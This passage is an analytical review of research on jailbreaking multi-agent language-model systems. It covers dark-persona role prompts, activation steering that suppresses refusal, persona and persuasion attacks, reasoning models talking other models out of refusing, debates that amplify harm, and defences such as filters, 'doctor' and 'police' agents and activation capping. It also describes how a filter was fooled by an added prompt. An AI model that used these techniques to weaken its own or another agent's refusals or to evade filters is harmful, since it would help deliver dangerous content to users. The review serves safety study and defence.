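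A repeated-attack experiment fits part of this account. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the attack text after each agent spoke, as well as in the role prompts, joint danger on dangerous tasks fell from 44.6% in round one to 3.1% in round three. On harmless tasks it hardly changed, from 71.6% to 73.3%. Dangerous messages must have built up in those conversations too, so that buildup can't be enough to bring back refusals, and the harmful request itself seems to matter.

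Refusals may also spread between agents. In one published conversation about a platform for historical animations, the planner suggested deceptive features and the assistant declined to help. The planner accepted the refusal, and the two agents politely discussed ethics for the rest of the conversation. "Self-reflection" isn't a very good name for this, since one agent corrected the other.

How joint danger changes from round to round depends on the model. On dangerous tasks, it rose from 60.0% to 66.2% and then 70.8% with Vicuna-13B, an open model. It stayed close to 40% with an early version of GPT-4, and with Gemini Pro it was above 50% for two rounds before falling to 23.1%. Developers therefore can't rely on longer conversations to make agents safer. The test also covered only three rounds, and many agents now work for far longer.

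### Which part of the attack does the work?

Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the attack on a smaller set of 60 harmless and 65 dangerous tasks, using AutoGen and GPT-3.5. For comparison, the last row of the table covers the highest-rated prompt from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks for chatbots.

| Version of the attack | Harmless tasks: process danger | Harmless tasks: joint danger, round 3 | Dangerous tasks: process danger | Dangerous tasks: joint danger, round 3 |
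|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 45.0% | 98.4% | 21.5% |
| Without the dark traits | 3.3% | 0% | 38.5% | 4.6% |
| Without the inducement instruction | 85.0% | 0% | 92.3% | 0% |
| Without the invented conversation | – | – | 92.3% | 9.2% |
| Popular chat jailbreak | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |

The dark traits account for most of the process danger. Without them, few conversations about harmless tasks contained anything dangerous, which isn't surprising, since nothing else in the attack would turn a harmless task into a harmful one. But both agents stayed dangerous through round three only when the traits were combined with the inducement instruction. That instruction is a fairly ordinary jailbreak technique, so the traits alone don't explain the attack's success.

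The popular jailbreak was far less effective. It produced a process danger of 40.0% on dangerous tasks, not much above the 31.2% that AutoGen had on the full set with no attack. Zhang and colleagues say that such prompts get around a model's defences without worsening the agent's "mental state". A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that people wrote these prompts to get one forbidden answer from a chatbot. They contain nothing that would make an agent act harmfully on a harmless task, or keep misbehaving after another agent has replied.

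The two routes were much stronger together than apart. On dangerous tasks, joint danger in round one was 13.1% through user input alone, 4.6% through role prompts alone and 38.4% through both. Someone who can't edit the role prompts therefore loses a lot, at least in AutoGen. (The percentages for user input alone don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 65. They would fit 38 tasks, so some results may be missing.)

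These rates are also less reliable than they look. In round three, the full attack had a joint danger rate of 21.5% on the small set, compared with 7.5% on the full set of dangerous tasks, with the same model and framework. The small set has five tasks from each category, so mild categories such as legal opinion carry more weight in it. But the change in weights would raise 7.5% only to about 12.5%, even if all the successes in the full set had come from its smallest categories. The rest of the gap must come from the particular tasks chosen or from differences between the runs. The large contrasts in the table are therefore more reliable than any single number.

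### Filters, a doctor and a police agent

Zhang and colleagues then tried to defend the same system against the full attack. They tested two filters on the user input: GPT-4 and Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content. They also tested two extra agents, a "doctor" that treats the other agents before they act and a "police" agent that criticises what they write.

| Defence | Harmless tasks: process danger | Harmless tasks: joint danger, round 3 | Dangerous tasks: process danger | Dangerous tasks: joint danger, round 3 |
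|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.0% | 98.4% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4 filter | 83.3% | 38.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 filter, with the filter itself under attack | 100% | 40.0% | 89.2% | 26.2% |
| Llama Guard filter | 98.3% | 45.0% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Police agent | 100% | 15.0% | 98.4% | 4.6% |
| Doctor agent | 21.6% | 0% | 26.2% | 1.5% |

GPT-4, used as a filter, caught 95.0% of the attacks on dangerous tasks, but a simple addition to the prompt, aimed at the filter, cut this to 6.2%. On harmless tasks, it caught only 16.7% even without that addition. Llama Guard caught 49.2% on dangerous tasks and 1.6% on harmless ones. Both filters read only the user input, so they could not detect an attack that came entirely through the role prompts.

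The police agent did not change process danger, because it acts only after an agent has written something dangerous. On dangerous tasks, joint danger in round one was 38.4% with or without the police agent. With it, joint danger fell to 4.6% by round three. That may be good enough if the agents act on their plan only at the end of the conversation, but not if they run code during it.

On their project's code page, Zhang and colleagues call the police agent an online defence and the doctor an offline one. The doctor works before the conversation starts. Each agent takes the personality test, and if its score is too high, the doctor receives its answers and role prompt. The doctor replaces the negative traits in the prompt with positive ones but keeps the job description. The agent then retakes the test, and the process repeats until its score is low enough.

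The doctor did best overall, though the GPT-4 filter did better on dangerous tasks when it wasn't under attack itself. Deleting half of the attack explains part of the doctor's success, but it did better than that alone would predict. When Zhang and colleagues attacked through user input alone, all of the conversations about harmless tasks still contained something dangerous, compared with 21.6% after the doctor's treatment. Assuming that the attack text was still in the user input, the positive traits in the new role prompts must also have given some protection.

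The doctor's passing score of 20 points is hard to make sense of. It allows an agent only two answers of "describes me somewhat". AutoGen's agents averaged over 30 with no attack, so the doctor would presumably rewrite the prompts of healthy agents too, and an average psychology student would also fail. Zhang and colleagues report average scores of 44 and 41 for agents treated by the doctor, well above the passing score, so either they measured those scores later or the treatment often stopped early. They don't report how well the agents did their jobs afterwards. The doctor could help a company if an intruder had changed its role prompts, but an attacker who runs the framework would leave it out.

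*MedSentry* (2025), a later study of medical multi-agent systems, uses a personality score more cautiously. It plants one dark-personality agent in a team and adds an enforcement agent that flags any agent scoring above a threshold. The enforcement agent cuts a flagged agent's channels to the others only if a check of that agent's messages then finds a safety violation.

### Does the test measure a personality?

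Across the four frameworks, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between agents' psychological test scores and whether their behaviour was dangerous. They take this as a sign that a dark psychological state leads to dangerous behaviour and that a test could predict it. But the attack text tells agents both to have dark traits and to act on them, so we'd expect it to raise the scores and the danger even if neither affected the other. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations because it pools results from different attacks with results from agents that weren't attacked.

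Comparing agents that have all had the same attack is more informative. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 99 out of 108 on the test, yet its joint danger in round three was 0% on both kinds of task. The early version of GPT-4 scored slightly lower, at about 97, but had joint danger of 40.0% on dangerous tasks. InternLM-20B scored about 102 and had 0%. Nine of the ten models have scores for dangerous tasks, and the correlation between those scores and joint danger in round three is about 0.3. Without Vicuna, which was highest on both, the correlation is almost exactly zero.

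The test predicts joint danger no better within a single model. In the main experiment with AutoGen, GPT-3.5 agents had similar average test scores on harmless tasks (82) and dangerous ones (79), but joint danger in the third and last round was 41.3% on the harmless tasks and 7.5% on the dangerous ones. GPT-4 Turbo agents wrote something dangerous in 83.3% of the conversations about harmless tasks, but their test score didn't predict that the two agents would never be dangerous together in the last round.

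Later experiments suggest that it's easy to get a model to score badly on a personality test. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on each of the same three traits. When they told the models to appear ruthless in a job assessment, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. The models had followed the instruction without becoming narcissists, and PsySafe's agents may have done the same.

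Changing a model's answers about itself doesn't necessarily change what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable, which raised their agreeableness scores a lot but had almost no effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that self-reports can predict behaviour when models are asked about their intentions in a specific task and then given the task in the same conversation. Across 11 models, the correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, excluding a test of implicit bias. Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, and the Dirty Dozen is much closer to those.

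These later studies cast doubt on using an agent's questionnaire answers to infer a psychological state that causes its behaviour. They don't directly refute PsySafe, because they used card games, factual questions and moral dilemmas rather than harmful requests. PsySafe's trait descriptions also did change behaviour, as the harmless tasks show. A developer could check whether an agent has a dark role prompt by reading the prompt, without a questionnaire.

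The measure of behaviour also has weaknesses, since the judge was the same version of GPT-3.5 that ran most of the agents. Zhang and colleagues compared its ratings with those of one human evaluator for the full attack in AutoGen. The human found slightly more danger. For example, the joint danger rate in round three on dangerous tasks was 24.6% by the human's ratings and 21.5% by GPT-3.5's. This similarity is reassuring about the overall rates, but it doesn't show whether the two agreed on individual conversations, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

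Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that psychological testing of agents isn't mature and that some agents behaved dangerously despite safe scores. They also say they don't know how the dark traits affect an agent or how far it identifies with them. More questionnaires probably won't settle that, because the answers come from the same model under the same prompt. Measuring the model's internal activity is more promising.

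## How a persona suppresses refusal inside the model

Researchers can measure and change the internal activity of open models, whose weights anyone can download. In one small open model, pushing that activity towards a compliant persona cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 2%. Other experiments suggest that a model playing a role still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but that the distinction affects its answer less. This is fairly good evidence that a persona can weaken refusal. There is much less evidence that an ordinary job role such as "planner" does the same, and almost none of this work took place inside a multi-agent framework.

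### Directions in a model's activations

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, known as the token's activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. We can treat a list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Some directions correspond roughly to concepts we can name, such as refusing a request.

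To find the direction for a trait, researchers usually record activations on two sets of examples, one that shows the trait (*P*) and one that shows its opposite (*N*). They then subtract one average from the other:

*v = mean of h(x) over P − mean of h(x) over N*

Here *h(x)* is the model's state for example *x* at a chosen layer and token. Averaging removes most of what varies from example to example, such as the topic, and keeps what differs consistently between the two sets. That includes unintended differences, so the choice of examples matters a lot.

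Once researchers have a direction, they can add it to the model's state while the model is running, which they call steering:

*h ← h + αv*

The number *α* sets the strength. They can also project the direction out, which removes whatever part of the state lies along it:

*h ← h − (h · v̂)v̂*

Here *v̂* is the direction scaled to length one, and *h · v̂* measures how far the state extends along it.

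Suppose a state has only two numbers, *h* = (2, 3), and the direction is *v̂* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *h · v̂* is 3.6. Adding five times the direction moves the state to (5, 7). Projecting the direction out of either the original or the steered state leaves (−0.16, 0.12), because the projection removes everything steering added.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a refusal direction and a persona direction from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The refusal direction was the difference between the models' average states on 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests. For the persona direction, they compared system prompts that told the model to be a forthcoming expert with ones that told it to withhold information. They then added the persona direction at layer 20 and gave the models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT,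 a standard test set.

The table shows the results for Llama. Every row except the first includes the persona steering at layer 20.

| Change to the model | Refused | Judged harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then projected out at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then projected out at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
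| Persona added, then projected out at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Persona added, random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |

Steering nearly eliminated refusals, but 56% of the steered answers were what Zhong and Li call "degenerate", meaning that they neither refused nor counted as harmful. Zhong and Li describe these answers as typically incoherent or off-topic. The steered model's answers to 50 harmless questions all stayed coherent, so steering hadn't broken the model altogether.

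Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model still computes a refusal but doesn't express it. They base this on where interventions worked. Adding the refusal direction early, at layer 14, didn't restore refusals, but adding it late partly did, as did projecting out the persona at a late layer. If they are right, the persona would block the refusal after the model computes it and before it reaches the output.

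Zhong and Li added the persona at layer 20, so it couldn't have changed how the earlier layers processed the request. A role prompt is part of the input from the first layer and could interfere at any stage. Their experiment shows that a change late in the model is enough to suppress refusal, but it doesn't quite establish that real role prompts work this way.

The 96.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because projecting out a direction at the layer where it was added simply cancels the addition, as in the example with two numbers. The comparison at layer 22 is stronger evidence because the persona had passed through further layers by then and the random direction was tested at the same place. Projecting out the persona there brought refusals back to 85.9%, while projecting out the random direction left them at 1.6%. Qwen showed a similar but smaller effect. It refused 69.0% of requests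 normally and 31.9% when steered. Projecting out the persona at layer 22 raised this to 75.7%, compared with 32.3% for a random direction.

The failure at layer 14 is harder to interpret. Automatic labeling classified 95.8% of those answers as harmful, but when GPT-4o separately rated how much harmful information they contained, the average was 0.01 out of 3. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may cause a different kind of failure, and they base their main claim on the projection results.

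It's also debatable whether the direction represents a persona. Half of the prompts that defined it told the model to refuse or deflect, so we'd expect the direction to be related to refusal. Zhong and Li reply that the persona and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. In Llama their cosine is −0.18, where −1 would mean exact opposites, so steering doesn't simply subtract refusal. But this "persona" seems closer to an instruction to answer everything than to a character or a job.

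### Role-play written in the prompt

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role-play delivered through prompt text. They wrote four templates, each with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. They filled these templates with harmful requests and with harmless ones matched in topic and form, then ran the resulting prompts on models from three families.

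They measured how differently a model represented the harmful and harmless requests at two places: the request itself and the tokens just before the answer. If *r* is the average difference without role-play and *δ* is the difference with it, the share that survives is:

*ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)*

A value near one means the original distinction is about as strong as before, and a value near zero means little of it is left. In successful jailbreaks, the distinction stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer began. In every comparison Chowdhury and colleagues could make, it was weaker there than when the model still refused. When they reversed some of the internal changes that role-play had caused, refusals came back, so those changes influence the answer.

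This supports Zhong and Li's general picture with evidence from actual role-play. It doesn't show that the model detects harm in a particular request, because *ρ* compares averages over many requests.

Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the effect of each part of a template depended on the other parts, so a part that did little alone could matter a great deal in combination. PsySafe's dark traits and inducement instruction were likewise more effective combined than used separately. The amount by which a persona weakens refusal may therefore not be fixed.

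### The Assistant Axis

Another approach measures how far a model has moved from its default persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) while they played 275 roles. The models answered the same 240 questions in each role, with five system prompts per role. Their activations varied mainly along one line, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was very close to the reviewers' end.

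The Assistant Axis is the average state of the default assistant minus the average state of the roles that the model fully played. To test whether it affects safety, Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks that assign a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. These produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common, though the models usually still gave a harmless answer. In one case, Llama played an eco-extremist and suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of the vandalism and cyberattacks it had suggested without steering.

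Lu and colleagues gave a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which suggests, when squared, that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. In roles at the assistant end, the model very rarely gave harmful answers. Distance from the assistant isn't dangerous in itself, though. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

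A model can also drift from its default assistant persona when nobody is attacking it. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models drifted far when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature, but stayed close to the default during coding and writing. A model's persona at any point depended mostly on the latest message, and practical questions tended to bring it back to the default. Qwen, told to play a broker of inside information, gave unethical answers at first. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

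That result is only limited reassurance for agents that write code, because their sessions usually run longer than 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found that many drifted from the assistant persona, some almost immediately and others after dozens of steps. Compressing the earlier conversation, as coding tools often do, didn't reliably reset the drift, but a single reminder prompt largely did. The models drifted mainly in their tone and in how they described themselves, so this isn't evidence that they refused less.

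A model may not need to leave the assistant persona to stop refusing. Zhong and Li extracted an Assistant Axis from their two smaller models and found it nearly at right angles to the compliant persona, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13. Steering towards compliance therefore moved the models very little along the axis, and if anything towards the assistant. A monitor that measured only this axis could miss the shift towards compliance.

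### Defences that act on activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop models from drifting too far, with a method they call activation capping:

*h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)*

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and *τ* is the lowest position on it that the method allows. The formula moves any state below *τ* up to *τ* and leaves other states unchanged. In the example with two numbers, the state extends 3.6 along the direction, so a *τ* of 5 would add 1.4 and move it from (2, 3) to (2.84, 4.12).

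They set the floor at about the typical value for the assistant and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the cut might be smaller on new jailbreaks. The original success rates were 65% to 89%, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of attacks working.

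Another option is to strengthen refusal directly. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, built a system that checks a model's activations for signs of a harmful request and adds the refusal direction if it finds them. They ran most of their tests on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from most chat models. Their attack success rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

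| Attack on Falcon-Mamba | No defence | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of a compliant answer | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

Role-play attacks were the hardest to counter. Their success rate fell further, to 17.5%, when Bosco and Srinivasan also suppressed a second direction that represented the persona. This suggests that role-play has an effect that strengthening refusal doesn't undo, which fits the idea that persona and refusal are separate but interact.

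This is only a suggestion, because the two-direction method failed on two other architectures. On Mistral-7B, a more conventional model, adding the refusal direction alone did not improve the defence against role-play. On Falcon-Mamba, the system did no better than a much simpler one that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same detector went off. Bosco and Srinivasan present their results as evidence about how refusal works and don't claim a stronger defence.

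All of these methods require access to the model while it runs. A developer who builds a multi-agent system on a company's closed model can't use them unless the company offers them.

### Persona prompts on GPT-4o

With closed models, outside researchers can only change the prompt and look at the answers. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films. An automated process combined and reworded the descriptions over 40 rounds, keeping the ones that led to the fewest refusals. The researchers put the best result in GPT-4o's system prompt and tested it on 520 requests from AdvBench and 1,200 jailbreak prompts from TrustLLM.

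On AdvBench, GPT-4o's refusals fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but its harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. On TrustLLM, refusals fell from 90.9% to 2.2% and harmful answers rose from 25.7% to 33.5%. On both benchmarks, most of the responses after the drop were neither refusals nor harmful.

The persona was more dangerous when combined with other attacks. A method that rewrites requests to be more persuasive got harmful answers to 54.6% of the AdvBench requests by itself and to 71.2% with the persona added. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think the persona weakens refusal, which makes it easier for the other attack to succeed.

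The original characters had little effect on GPT-4o. Even with the most effective of the 35, it refused 93.7% of the AdvBench requests, while GPT-4o-mini refused only 47.5% with its most effective character. So at least for GPT-4o, playing a character wasn't enough, and the attack depended on wording that the process had selected for avoiding refusals.

They also tried three defences that change only the prompt. The figures are refusal rates for GPT-4o, so higher is safer.

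| Defence | AdvBench | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Telling the model not to adopt a bad persona | 48.5% | 18.8% |
| Rewording the persona prompt | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Telling the model to put safety first | 16.2% | 11.2% |

None came close to restoring the original refusal rates. The warning about bad personas did best on AdvBench with GPT-4o, but with GPT-4o-mini it raised refusals only from 1.3% to 5.0%. Refusals are also the wrong measure here, since most of the answers weren't harmful to begin with. These results are for 2024 models and are weak evidence of how well today's models resist the same prompts.

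### Does an ordinary job role weaken refusal?

Most agents in a framework are planners, programmers or reviewers. Lu and colleagues' results give some reason to think such roles are fairly safe, because reviewers, consultants and analysts are close to the default assistant, and roles near it rarely gave harmful answers.

Malicious characters also seem to produce a pattern of activations inside the model that other jailbreaks produce only weakly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a single feature of a model's activations that responds strongly to jailbreaks with a persona. When one of these was compared with a jailbreak of another kind, the feature was stronger for the persona jailbreak 93% of the time. The other kinds include requests that pose as historical research, which is closer to how a professional role might disguise a harmful task. *Character as a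 Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for a model its researchers had trained to have an evil character. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the direction for that character, while direct malicious requests didn't. However, all the direct requests had failed, so the difference could reflect whether a request worked rather than what type it was.

If a job role weakens refusal, it may therefore do so by a different route. The most direct test is in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of WebThinker, a system that gives a model several research roles and has it write a report. The researchers gave the model QwQ-32B harmful questions alone, then with the prompt for each role, and then as tasks that WebThinker had derived from the questions for that role. The attack success rate, measured as the share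 of answers containing none of a list of refusal phrases, was 9.9% for the questions alone.

| Role | Role prompt and harmful question | Task derived for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 13% | 51% |
| Research assistant | 13% | 59% |
| Web explorer | 15% | 58% |
| Writing assistant | 22% | 76% |
| Article editor | 13% | 57% |

The role prompts alone had a small effect. Chen and colleagues apparently used the 313 StrongREJECT questions, since 9.9% is 31 of them. If so, the 95% interval for the planner's increase is about −2 to 8 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance. The writing assistant's increase is more convincing, with an interval of about 6 to 18 points. But the same paper also reports a rate of 7% for QwQ-32B alone, so the baseline seems to vary by nearly as much as the planner's increase.

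The derived tasks had a much larger effect, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the roles. But the request changed too, so the result doesn't show that the roles caused the effect. Asking an editor to improve a section of a report is different from asking an openly harmful question, and a model with no role might also agree to make the improvements. Giving the model the same derived tasks without the role prompts would have separated the two effects.

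Chen and colleagues also read the model's activations, which provides rare evidence from inside an agent system. They trained one classifier to detect refusal and another to detect harmful content. While the writing assistant worked, the classifiers detected harmful content but no refusal. This resembles what Chowdhury and colleagues found with role-play. But Chen and colleagues measured the activations without changing them, so they haven't shown that the role caused this pattern.

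Two other studies suggest that the effect of a role varies a lot. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that role prompts shared by ordinary users changed the attack success rate, initially 14%, by between −10 and +50 percentage points. Some roles made models safer, and the effect of a given persona also depended on the model and the attack. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on models and found that each of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Both personas had personality traits, and the experiment didn't include one with just a name, so it can't show whether simply having a role would have been enough.

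## Persuasion and group pressure between models

Messages from one agent can lead another to stop refusing harmful requests, even if neither has a harmful role prompt. In experiments from 2026, ordinary persuasion techniques raised three recent models' compliance from 35% to 51% when they were asked for help making regulated drugs. Models can use the same techniques on each other, and groups of debating agents often give more harmful answers than a single model. Recent models seem to give way mostly when they can't check what they read, which isn't quite the same as giving in to pressure, although researchers tend to describe these effects in terms of social psychology.

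### Four ways to frame a request

The table shows four framings that might lead an assistant to reveal the ending of a detective novel despite instructions not to, and how each could arise between agents without anyone planning it.

| Framing | Harmless example | How it could arise between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Saying that the author has given permission | The message comes from an agent with the title of chief executive |
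| Commitment | Asking who the victim is, then who the suspects are, then who did it | The agent has already completed the early steps of a task |
| Social proof | Saying that every other assistant gave the answer | Two other agents have already approved the plan |
| Nested fiction | Asking for a story whose hero watches a play that names the killer | The task is to write a script or run a simulation |

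DeepInception (2023) made nested fiction well known. The attack asks a model to imagine a scene whose characters imagine another scene, and so on for several layers. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) drew its persuasion techniques from decades of research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, cites a 2024 analysis that identified forty techniques and grouped them into thirteen strategies.

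### Persuasion techniques that work on people

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper, in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. Each principle had a persuasive prompt and a control prompt. For authority, the user claimed in the persuasive prompt that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, and in the control prompt that a man with no knowledge of AI had promised this. The user then asked the model to call them a jerk. Across this request and one about restricted substances, the persuasive prompts raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

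GPT-4o mini was a small model that didn't reason before answering. In a follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on. They asked for help making six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version, 126,000 in all. The persuasive prompts raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

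| Principle | Insulting the user, GPT-4o mini | Making a regulated substance, three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (a sense of shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

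The newer models resisted better, though the two requests differ too much for a direct comparison. Compliance still rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the persuasion attempt, and in one case it stated that the user was trying to flatter the model.

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies, but the published examples don't isolate that effect. The control gives the model the request alone, while the persuasive version first has it answer an easier request of the same kind. The conversation then already contains an example of compliance and, for the drug requests, some relevant chemistry, which could raise compliance even if the model has no tendency to stay consistent. An earlier question on an unrelated topic would have made a better control. Excluding commitment, the average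 rise for the newer models would be about 12 percentage points.

The 16-point rise also applies only to borderline requests, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The same techniques might have much less effect on requests the models almost always refuse. Meincke and colleagues also warn that the effects depend on the wording of each prompt, so the table doesn't rank the principles.

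### Models that talk other models out of refusing

In those experiments, people wrote the persuasive prompts, but a model can write them too. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models to get harmful information out of other models. Each attacker had ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests. It opened each conversation with a greeting and could plan its next message in reasoning hidden from the target. Three judge models scored the target's replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. The attack success rate was the share of the 70 requests that reached a 5.

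The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests, but a request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target reached a 5. Many small chances add up, as with the repeated attempts in ChatDev. If the pairings were independent, a 9.4% success rate in each would be enough to reach 97%, so we can infer little about a typical conversation from the headline figure.

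The differences between models are more informative, although these rates also appear to count the best of several conversations. Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring answers to 2.86% of the requests, compared with 61.43% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Qwen often revealed its tactics to the target, or got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes got the harmful answer and then refused to continue.

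When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 reached a 5 on only 4.28% of them. The conversations clearly made a difference, but it's less clear that persuasion did, because the attackers also had ten turns to rephrase a request or approach it gradually, while the control had one. The attackers used flattery or rapport in 84.75% of their messages and an educational or research framing in 68.56%. These figures show how often the attackers tried each tactic, largely following suggestions in their system prompt, not how well it worked.

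### When agents debate a harmful request

Agents can also push each other towards a harmful answer when none of them is trying to. In a multi-agent debate, several agents criticise each other's answers to a question for a few rounds, then one agent writes the final answer. Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, gave harmful requests to four debate systems and to single models with a standard assistant prompt. They also reworded the requests as a fictional dispute whose characters press each other for details. The attacker could write the requests but couldn't change the agents. GPT-4o scored each message from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives averages over four models and two sets of requests.

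| System | Plain request: worst message | Plain request: final answer | Reworded request: worst message | Reworded request: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Multi-Persona | 3.43 | 2.20 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 2.66 | 1.59 | 4.08 | 2.78 |
| ChatEval | 2.44 | 1.61 | 4.39 | 3.05 |
| AgentVerse | 3.40 | 2.62 | 4.35 | 3.45 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that multi-agent debate is inherently more fragile than a single model. Their main comparison sets the worst of several debate messages against a single answer, which favours the single model. This comparison makes sense only if the attacker can read the whole debate. The abstract's figures of 28.14% and 80.34% are the smallest and largest relative increases in the worst message's score after rewording, not harmfulness levels before and after it.

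Comparing final answers is fairer. With plain requests, the debate's final answer was more harmful on average than the single model's in all 32 combinations of system, model and request set, but with reworded requests it was less harmful in eight of them. Rewording alone raised the single model's score to 2.60, about the same as AgentVerse's final answers to plain requests. Debate made the biggest difference when the single model kept refusing. On one set of reworded requests, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 1.01 alone and between 3.13 and 4.58 in the debates.

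A debate can make an answer more detailed even if no agent sets out to do harm. Suppose three agents discuss how to bake bread. One answers that you mix flour, water and yeast and bake the dough. A second criticizes the answer as vague, and the third adds the quantities, temperature and baking time. None of them was assigned to check whether the question should be answered. If one agent gives even a rough outline in reply to a harmful question, the same process can fill in the gaps. A similar process may explain ChatDev's fuller answers in the *Evil Geniuses* experiments.

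Some roles may also require an agent to argue against a refusal. In Multi-Persona, an "angel" agent takes a position and a "devil" agent has to challenge it, so if the angel declines to answer, the devil may have to argue for answering.

The scores rose over the rounds. In Multi-Persona with GPT-4o and reworded requests, the average score of the worst message went from about 2.2 in the first round to 3.2 in the last. But the later rounds include only the debates that were still going. If debates ended early when agents agreed to refuse, the average would rise without any individual debate getting worse. In the first round, most agents also wrote more harmful material than the single model did, which suggests that their roles matter as well as the repeated exchanges.

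### Do models go along with a group?

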